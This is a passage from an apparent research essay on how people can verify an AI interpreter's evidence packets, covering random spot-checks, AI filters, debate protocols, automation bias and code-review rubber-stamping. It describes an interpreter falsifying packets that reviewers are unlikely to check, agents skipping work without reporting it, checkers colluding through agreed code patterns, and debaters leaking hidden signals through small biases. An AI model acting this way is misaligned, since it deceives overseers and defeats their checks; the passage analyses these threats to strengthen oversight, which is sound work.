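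AI agents can do some of the mapping. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had an agent map how the equations in a mathematical reference work depend on one another. At each stage, every equation had to pass a check or be listed with a reason, because an agent working alone may skip work without reporting it. An interpreter could draft a map of its own packets, but one protecting a false packet would leave that packet off.

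It is safer for people to list the evidence a conclusion needs before the interpreter submits anything. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, do this for agents that reconfigure computer networks. Their "completion contract" lists every observation the system needs before it can declare a change finished, where each one must come from, and what counts as success. The agents cannot edit the contract. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if whoever writes the contract forgets a requirement, the system may accept a change that didn't work.

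A dependency map has the same weakness. Suppose there are really 44 decisive packets and the map misses four. Each of those four has only a 5.5% chance of being checked and a 3.1% chance of exposure, and a strategic interpreter that knew the map would falsify one of them. Reviewers could ask whether the conclusion depends on each packet in the random sample, but a sample of 550 has only a 20% chance of including any of the missing four. A better approach is for a second person to make a map without seeing the first. If a packet appears on only one map, either one person overlooked it or the other included it unnecessarily.

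Marking too many packets as decisive also reduces the time left for random checks. If people marked 500 to be safe, checking them would take 1,100 hours and leave enough time for only 90 random checks. Even if those 90 checks found no false packets, more than 300 of the rest could still be false.

### Letting AI systems check first

The developer could instead have AI systems rerun all 10,000 packets and send people only the doubtful ones. Machine time is not a serious obstacle, since MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on a whole AI-written project.

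Some companies already filter their agents' output this way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents or were piloting them for *Measuring Agents in Production*. All the teams that used AI judges combined them with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each output, and experts received the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams was automating clinicians' requests for insurance approval.

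Without the random share, nobody would find out what the filter misses. With it, the developer can estimate the number of false packets in the whole pile:

N_f × (x_f / n_f) + N_p × (x_p / n_p).

The filter flags N_f packets and passes N_p. People check a random n_f of the flagged packets and n_p of the passed ones, and find x_f and x_p false. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to estimate how often a language model answers correctly, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The estimate works even if that confidence is badly wrong, because it relies only on the random draw within each group.

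Suppose the filter flags 600 packets and passes 9,400. People check 200 of the flagged packets and find 100 false, which suggests that about 300 of the 600 are false. They also check 390 of the passed packets and find 8 false, which suggests about 193 more among the 9,400. By these estimates, the filter missed roughly 39% of the false packets. That figure is uncertain because finding 8 false packets in 390 checks is compatible with about 80 to 380 false packets among those passed.

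Human errors make the estimate even rougher. If reviewers catch 57% of the false packets in both groups, the true totals are higher than the reviewers' counts, but the share of false packets that the filter misses is still 39%. But if reviewers overlook the same problems as the filter, they will catch a smaller share of the false packets that passed, and the filter will look better than it is.

The filter helps people find false packets, but it does not make a clean sample of the passed packets stronger evidence that the rest are sound. Even if all 390 had been sound, the upper bound for the passed group would have been about 72 false packets, or 127 at a 57% catch rate.

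Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how much the AI's verdicts can add to a random human sample. Let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. If people check a fraction q of N packets at random, their estimate of the false-packet rate is as precise as one from

N / [1 + (1 − q)(1 − R²) / q]

human checks without the AI's help. The filter in the example has an R² of about 0.28, so 590 human checks would be worth about 800. At an R² of 0.7, they would be worth about 1,730. More AI ratings cannot replace people entirely. To match the precision of n human checks, the developer always needs at least n × (1 − R²) real ones. Kim treats the human ratings as correct, so the formula doesn't account for what reviewers miss.

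In Kim's method, the human verdicts remain the main evidence and the AI's verdicts make the estimate more precise. Choi and colleagues also considered using people only to measure the AI judge's error rates, then relying on the judge's verdicts after correcting for those errors. They tested this on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, pairing eight models as answerers and judges. Only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer human labels with this approach than with a plain random check, and on a set of questions with images, none would have.

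The judges' main fault was accepting too many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but relying on it would have required about four times as many human labels as a random check. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. An AI checker could look even more accurate on evidence packets. If 95% of the packets are sound, a checker that accepts all of them will be right 95% of the time and catch none of the false ones.

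### The doubtful pile and the confident passes

The number of doubtful cases depends partly on how well the interpreter keeps its records. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited claims from four automated research systems. It labelled each claim "supported", "drifted" if it did not match its evidence, or "unverifiable" if the records held too little information to tell. The audit could not verify 7.2% of the records from the researchers' own system, which keeps links between claims, sources and code, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other three systems. At those rates, 720 to 5,860 of an interpreter's 10,000 packets would be doubtful, and the reviewers have time to check 590.

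Many of the unverifiable claims would be sound. When an AI model with web access looked for more evidence on the 198 unverifiable records, it found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35. People also reviewed 20 of the audit's records and kept the automated label for 14. They changed the other six to "supported", in five cases because they found experiment records that had been missing. The 20 records were not a random sample, and the reviewers could look up evidence that the automated audit had not seen, so the 70% agreement is not an accuracy rate. The review does show how missing records can fill the human queue with sound claims.

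False evidence that the filter passes with confidence is the opposite problem, and a more dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by taking six genuine evidence files, each documenting a successful change to a network, and making four altered versions of each. One contained an outdated snapshot, one included output from an undeclared command, one had an observation that a later observation contradicted, and one presented a summary as raw data. Two AI verifiers assessed every file three times and accepted all 24 altered files every time.

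A rule-based checker, which the researchers had written in advance for those four defects, rejected all 24 and accepted the genuine files, but it would not detect a fifth kind of defect. The AI verifiers were small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and a leading model might have done better. Still, the defects they missed were all visible in the files.

A developer should write a rule for every defect it can define exactly. For example, a script can compare the number of examples an agent scored with the number in its plan. The AI checker can look for problems that nobody has written a rule for, and the random sample that humans check measures what gets past both.

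### Shared blind spots and collusion

Adding a second AI checker helps less than one might expect if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false packets. If their errors are independent, 4% will get past both, or 20 out of 500 false packets. With a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% will get past both, or 44 out of 500.

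Choosing models from different families is a weak remedy. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the two types it compares err in the same places.

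Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

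Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The developer gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "patching these heads lowers refusal" and "patching these heads does not lower refusal". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. In the experiments, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect the rest, because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which made their answers consistent.

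An AI checker could also pass false packets on purpose. It might share the interpreter's goals, which is more plausible if both are copies of one model. The interpreter might then mark the packets it wants passed with an agreed pattern in the code. People can check a random sample of the passed packets to estimate how many false ones get through, whether by accident or by collusion. The sample would probably miss a single false decisive packet, though, so people should still check the decisive packets themselves.

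### Proofs in which one error shows up almost everywhere

A sample is likely to miss a single false packet because the error is in only one place. In a probabilistically checkable proof, any error that matters affects a large part of the text. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that anyone with an ordinary mathematical proof can rewrite it in this form. The checker reads only a few randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A properly written proof of a true claim always passes, while any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so its chance of surviving 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

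The constructions rely on the fact that two different polynomial curves of degree at most d meet at no more than d points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. Given 10,000 numbers, there is one curve of degree at most 9,999 that passes through all of them. A table can then list the curve's height at a million points, using clock arithmetic to keep the numbers small. Changing one of the original numbers produces a different curve, which matches the old one at no more than 9,999 of the million points. At least 99% of the table therefore changes, and comparing the old and new tables at a single random point would very probably reveal the difference. A complete proof also needs tests to show that the table comes from such a curve and that the original numbers obey the rules of the claim.

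To write those rules as equations, someone has to state the claim exactly. They can do that for "this code, run on these 400 requests, gives a logit difference of 1.2", but not currently for "these three heads detect harm", because nobody has a formula for harm. A proof of the first claim could replace rerunning the code, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether the result supports the second claim.

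Mathematicians have a version of this problem even though their terms are exact. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Mei and Douglas tested AI judges on formal versions of mathematical statements and found that between 4.4% and 35.2% of the versions the judges accepted were wrong, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the formal version of an equation rested on assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a computer would have accepted a proof that established nothing. Adding numerical tests and a search for empty proofs reduced the share of accepted statements that were wrong to between 1.9% and 9.2%, but the combined method rejected 15–45% of the correct statements.

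### Debate between AI systems

Debate can work with claims in ordinary language, because a person judges the last step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until the dispute is about something a person can check. In the invented packet about refusals, the opponent might argue that the three heads detect weapons rather than harm, and then narrow this to the claim that they would respond to a museum curator's harmless question about an old rifle. The judge could check that claim with one run of the model.

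If each step splits the argument in two, about 14 choices lead from the overall conclusion to any one of 10,000 packets. Theory suggests the judge's work can stay small even for large problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation built from a million logic gates, the judge needs to read at most about 23 bits of the debate. Debate can also bring in evidence that the interpreter left out, which checking the submitted packets cannot do.

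This depends on the honest debater being able to find the error in a dishonest argument. *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an honest opponent who cannot factor the number could not reliably say which.

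In the obfuscated-arguments problem, one debater defends a long argument and the other insists that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge may be unable to tell whether the argument is flawed or the critic is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust an argument only if random checking would work, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail. A conclusion that depends on many decisive packets meets neither condition.

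A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), partly solves this problem. Its protocol lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it can't reliably tell which probabilities are wrong, and on average it loses. An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which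 the researchers later corrected by changing a definition.

The corrected theorem guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. By design, the protocol may reject true conclusions that have no stable argument, but it still protects against false ones.

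The 40 decisive packets would probably fail this condition. If each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are true is 67%. At 98% each, the chance falls to 45%, so a drop of one percentage point per packet makes a likely conclusion unlikely. To make the argument stable, the developer would need overlapping evidence, so that the conclusion could still hold if a few packets were false.

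### Honest debates with side effects

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater in the 2023 protocol can also win honestly while pursuing another aim. In that protocol, a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. Both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small differences. A debater can use this tolerance to shift every report slightly up or down according to some hidden yes-or-no fact.

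Small enough nudges change the debater's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. But the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of the nudge and T is the number of steps. For example, a debater might truthfully argue that a bridge is unsafe but pick the evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

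As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge any single report or the average error over the last W reports. This catches steady nudges above a size proportional to 1/√W. Catching nudges a tenth as large takes a window 100 times as long, which gives the judge more to check.

The theorems concern a mathematical model, not a test with real AI systems, and they do not show that debate produces wrong verdicts. They do matter when people do not trust the interpreter. It could win every debate with true findings but choose those findings to steer the reviewers, or it could use small biases in its numbers to signal to a colluding checker.

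### How far interpretability claims fit

Debate is best suited to claims about what will happen in an experiment, because the opponent can run the model too and a person can settle the dispute by looking at the result. It is less suited to claims about what a component is "for", because the debate may end in a question experts disagree on, such as whether the doubtful "previous-token head" deserves its name.

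A claim that something does not exist is even harder to check. An opponent can refute "the model has no hidden goal" by finding the mechanism behind one. If it finds nothing, how much the judge learns depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden goal if there was one, which is difficult to measure.

Interpreters could make more of their claims testable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants on tasks such as predicting the effects of interventions on a model, and suggests asking them for claims that people can test. For example, an interpreter that says three heads detect harm could be required to predict how far patching those heads will reduce the model's preference for refusing each of 1,000 new requests. The developer would freeze the predictions, and people would then choose some at random and test them by patching the heads.

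This makes checking an informal claim a little like checking a probabilistically checkable proof, because a wrong explanation should produce wrong predictions in many places. If 20% of the predictions are wrong, 14 random tests have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong prediction. Once the code is running, 14 tests take little longer than one. But if the explanation fails only when a request contains one rare phrase, nearly all the predictions will be right, and the tests will probably miss the exception.

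## Why reviewers miss false items: laboratory studies of deference and rarity

Spot-checking finds only the false items that reviewers notice. If the rough catch rate of 57% is right, someone who spends two hours on a false packet still passes it more than four times in ten. Laboratory experiments point to two causes: even skilled and conscientious people defer to a machine's output, and they miss errors that they rarely encounter.

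### Errors of commission and omission

People who work with a machine tend to accept its output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. Aviation researchers first described this tendency and called it automation bias. A standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as a pilot following a wrong instruction from an automated system, and errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a fault because no warning light came on.

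Someone reviewing an evidence packet can make errors of commission or omission. A reviewer who reads that three attention heads detect harm, sees a 70% drop in the results and agrees may be making an error of commission. A reviewer who doesn't look for a missing control because an AI filter has already passed the packet is making an error of omission. The experiments on AI advice described below test only commission, although omission is probably the greater risk for reviewers who work behind a filter.

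The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these mistakes in terms of attention. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their view that automation bias and a related problem, complacency, both come from monitoring the machine too little. Complacent operators check an automated system less often than they should and so miss its failures. Both problems tend to get worse when people have a lot to do, as when a developer asks five people to sample 10,000 packets.

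Reliable machines make complacency more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though they still did worse than people who did the whole task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. So if an interpreter improves from 20% false packets to 1%, its reviewers may become less likely to notice the false ones that remain.

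### Radiologists who receive a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the best-known recent experiment on errors of commission, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

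Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The higher figure in each pair comes from mammograms with a correct suggestion, which probably helped. The drop therefore overstates how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison directly, since its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of one set of scans as unremarkable. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans, they rated only 23.3% as unremarkable. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 46.7%,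 and the figure for very experienced readers did not change. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Experience helped in both experiments, but computer aids can also hurt skilled people more than less skilled ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. A developer that gives its best reviewers an AI summary of each packet could be making their reviews worse.

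Reminding reviewers that a machine wrote the packet is unlikely to make them much warier. In another experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, clinicians received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Bad advice reduced their accuracy about equally under either label.

### When people keep their own answer

Other experiments have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

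In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, the public in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. On those figures, a developer would have more reason to worry about reviewers rejecting sound packets than accepting false ones.

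The percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. On wrong-advice trials alone, the adjusted rates of switching to the wrong answer were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The rejection figures are also probably much too high. About half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice on 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, because the study coded anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice. The number of trials fits this reading. If every easy round with AI advice counted, the public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials, and the paper reports 1,592.

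The low rates of wrong switching are still evidence that people don't simply do what a machine tells them. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and paid little attention to whether it was an AI or a person, which is roughly how a sensible reviewer should behave. Their training may be the reason, but they were also better at the task from the start. They got 77% correct in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The public sample also dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took part.

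Timing may explain part of the contrast with the radiologists. Participants in the aircraft task had to give an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the mammogram. An evidence packet resembles the mammogram experiment in this respect, since the reviewer reads the interpreter's conclusion first.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Rarity also lowers the catch rate, even when people have no machine to defer to. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in pictures a little like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

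Researchers have since found this rare-target effect, also called the low-prevalence effect, in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect, with no clear difference between novices and professionals. Small studies tended to report bigger effects than large ones, which suggests that journals published too few weak results, so the average effect is probably somewhat inflated.

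Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the patients in the caseload had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

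The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a game in which players screen baggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 packets are false, but only ten of those contain made-up data. Together, the five reviewers would open about one of the ten every five months. They could be good at finding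 ordinary false packets but have almost no practice at finding those with made-up data, which matter most.

### How rarity lowers the catch rate

Psychologists usually explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Caruso and colleagues found that rarity strongly changes the criterion, making searchers readier to answer that nothing is there, but has no reliable effect on sensitivity.

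Suppose a reviewer gives each packet a suspicion score. Sound packets score 0 on average and false ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer rejects any packet above a threshold. If p is the false-packet rate, the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/p × A/M],

where A is the cost of rejecting a sound packet and M is the cost of passing a false one. If the two mistakes cost the same and half the packets are false, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer catches 84% of the false packets. If 5% are false, it rises to about 2.5 and the catch rate falls to 32%. At 1%, it rises to 3.3 and the catch rate is only 10%. The reviewer's sensitivity is the same in all three cases.

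Most searchers don't go that far, but the formula shows why the habit is usually sensible. When something is very rare, most suspicions are false alarms. The habit is a mistake when misses are much worse than false alarms. For example, if 1% of packets are false and passing a false one is 99 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best threshold is back to 1 and the catch rate is back to 84%. But people cannot easily reset their criterion to suit the stakes. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who ran the mammography study, says that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it.

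A shift in the radiologists' criterion may not fully explain the clinic results. Their misses rose from 12% to 30%, and if only the criterion had moved, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%, which suggests that the radiologists also became somewhat worse at telling the cases apart. But there were only 50 healthy cases in the clinic, so the difference could be due to chance.

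Reviewers may miss rare items because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. The researchers hesitate to conclude that it explains the whole increase, since that would contradict two decades of other work. Their finding fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people miss a machine's failures because their attention is elsewhere.

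Haste may also explain why people miss rare items. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the 2005 experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among other objects. The miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. But when people could press a key to take back their last answer, they missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool but pressed the "absent" key too quickly.

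### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer may also stop early because more checking doesn't seem worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. With t hours of checking, the catch rate is

s = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The experts' rough catch rate of 57% in 2.2 hours corresponds to a κ of about 2.6 hours.

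Let H be the number of hours that catching a false packet saves, after subtracting the time it takes to fix it. Another hour of checking pays as long as the chance of finding an error in that hour, multiplied by H, is more than the hour it costs. The best time to stop is therefore

t = κ ln(pH/κ).

If the false-packet rate p is below κ/H, checking is a net loss and the reviewer should not start. The table applies the formula to evidence packets.

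| False-packet rate | Best check if a catch saves 100 hours | Best check if a catch saves 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 hours, catching 74% | 9.5 hours, catching 97% |
| 5% | 1.7 hours, catching 48% | 7.7 hours, catching 95% |
| 1% | No check | 3.5 hours, catching 74% |
| 0.1% | No check | No check |

The catch rate falls as errors become rarer, this time because the reviewer spends less time looking. In the first column, 2.6% of all packets are false and get through, whether 10% or 5% of the interpreter's packets were false to begin with. A better interpreter saves the reviewers time, but it doesn't reduce the number of false packets they pass until it is so reliable that they should stop checking.

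This calculation undervalues checks in a random sample because it treats each packet on its own. Each of the 590 sampled packets represents about 17 in the pile, so when a reviewer passes a false one, the 9,410 unopened packets also look better than they are. A reviewer who weighs an hour of work only against the harm from the packet being checked will therefore stop too soon. The harm from a mistake also usually falls on someone other than the reviewer who spends the hour.

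Trusting an AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but misses more errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. If a developer is unsure how often its interpreter is wrong, reviewers should assume a rate on the high side.

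Lijo tested the idea using copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model, as reviewers instead of people. They checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures and at most one planted error. Lijo instructed them to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. Nearly all the reviewers checked either everything or nothing. When told that 2% of the briefs contained errors, three in four checked nothing. When told 10% or more, they all checked every figure.

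In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. Reviewers who knew this let no errors through. Of the 40 reviewers who were told the rate was 3%, 29 did not look anything up, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, since 26 of 40 reviewers called the number unverified and then checked nothing.

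These results are weak evidence about human reviewers, who usually aren't given the costs in writing. They do apply to AI systems that check packets before people see them. If a developer tells its AI checker how reliable the interpreter has been, the checker may skip the check.

AI checkers can also be deferential. Roy and colleagues ran a small pilot in which AI models answered questions about medical images and then received a false finding. The strongest model gave up 1 of 13 correct answers when the finding came from a software tool, and 10 of 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The models' stated reasons almost never mentioned the disagreement. Either the attribution to a radiologist or the format could explain the difference, but an interpreter's write-up is also persuasive prose.

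### From glances at images to hours with a notebook

People in these experiments mostly made decisions in seconds, and some of their errors came from working that fast. The five reviewers share 590 checks a quarter, or about nine each a week, so they won't pass a false packet by hitting the wrong key in a hurry. They can also return to a packet and change their verdict. Fleck and Mitroff similarly doubted that rarity explains missed tumours, because radiologists often spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

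The later mammography study weakens that argument, because its radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic despite working at their normal pace. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory experiments in which neither forcing slower responses nor having two people search together improved the detection of rare targets. If the same holds for packets, a second reviewer would add less than the earlier calculation suggested, at least when the two work together.

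Rarity may affect packet reviewers less than it affects searchers in the laboratory, because packet reviewers rarely learn what they missed. The criterion shifts more when searchers learn after every trial whether they were right, since they are nearly always told that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues explain that in some tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who hardly ever see a false packet might similarly start rejecting sound ones for missing error bars.

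The type of check also matters. If a rerun gives a correlation of 0.72 and the packet reports 0.66, the difference is easy to see. Deciding whether three heads respond to harm or to weapons is much more like the mammogram task, because the evidence is ambiguous and the interpreter has already suggested an answer. It may be even harder than finding a tumour that is somewhere in the image, because the reviewer has to think of the rival explanation alone. A fluent write-up could make the reviewer less likely to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident AI prose increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

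Long reviews also require sustained attention, which people struggle to maintain for hours when they are only monitoring. Packet reviewers may stay attentive longer, because running code and choosing the next test are more active than watching a screen. We would need field data to know how well they do over months.

The experiments give good reason to expect the catch rate to fall when false packets are rare, but a developer can't use them to predict by how much. The 57% estimate is probably too high, because the experts behind it recorded 87 failures in 30 outputs and so had reason to keep looking. A criterion shift large enough to produce the radiologists' drop from 88% to 70% would lower packet reviewers' catch rate from 57% to about 32%. With 100 false packets among the 10,000, the chance that 590 checks expose at least one would then fall from 97% to 85%. If the checks found none, the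 upper bound on the number of false packets would rise from about 90 to about 160.

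## Drift toward rubber-stamping in code review and approval prompts

Software development offers field data on reviewers because coding agents now submit changes to thousands of public projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code and records what reviewers do. Each proposed change, called a pull request, stays separate from the main version of the code until somebody merges it. In code review, another developer reads the change, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections.

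Long before agents wrote code, a typical review involved few people, a short discussion and a fast approval, according to older research summarised in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link the size of a change and its spread across files to reviewers' workload and the detection of defects. The concern about agents is that a large volume of mostly good code will encourage reviewers to rubber-stamp changes, approving them without the inspection that approval is supposed to certify.

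### Approvals rise with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths and pooled the matching tenths from everyone.

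| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Many reviewers did not follow the trend. In the second half of their reviews, 52% approved more often than in the first half, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change.

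Reviewers went from one approval in every 3.6 reviews to one in every 2.4. The final rate is below half, but that doesn't rule out widespread rubber-stamping, because a pull request can go through several reviews. Someone who comments twice and then approves has made three reviews and one approval.

Approval rates rose only for agents' code. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written code and 30.7% for agents' code. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' rate was about ten percentage points higher. These rates describe groups of reviewers rather than individuals followed over time, because only 26 people had enough data for that comparison.

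### Earned trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have trusted the agents more because they had seen them do good work. They may have had too much to review, which would fit the rise in the median delay before a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews, which the researchers call habituation.

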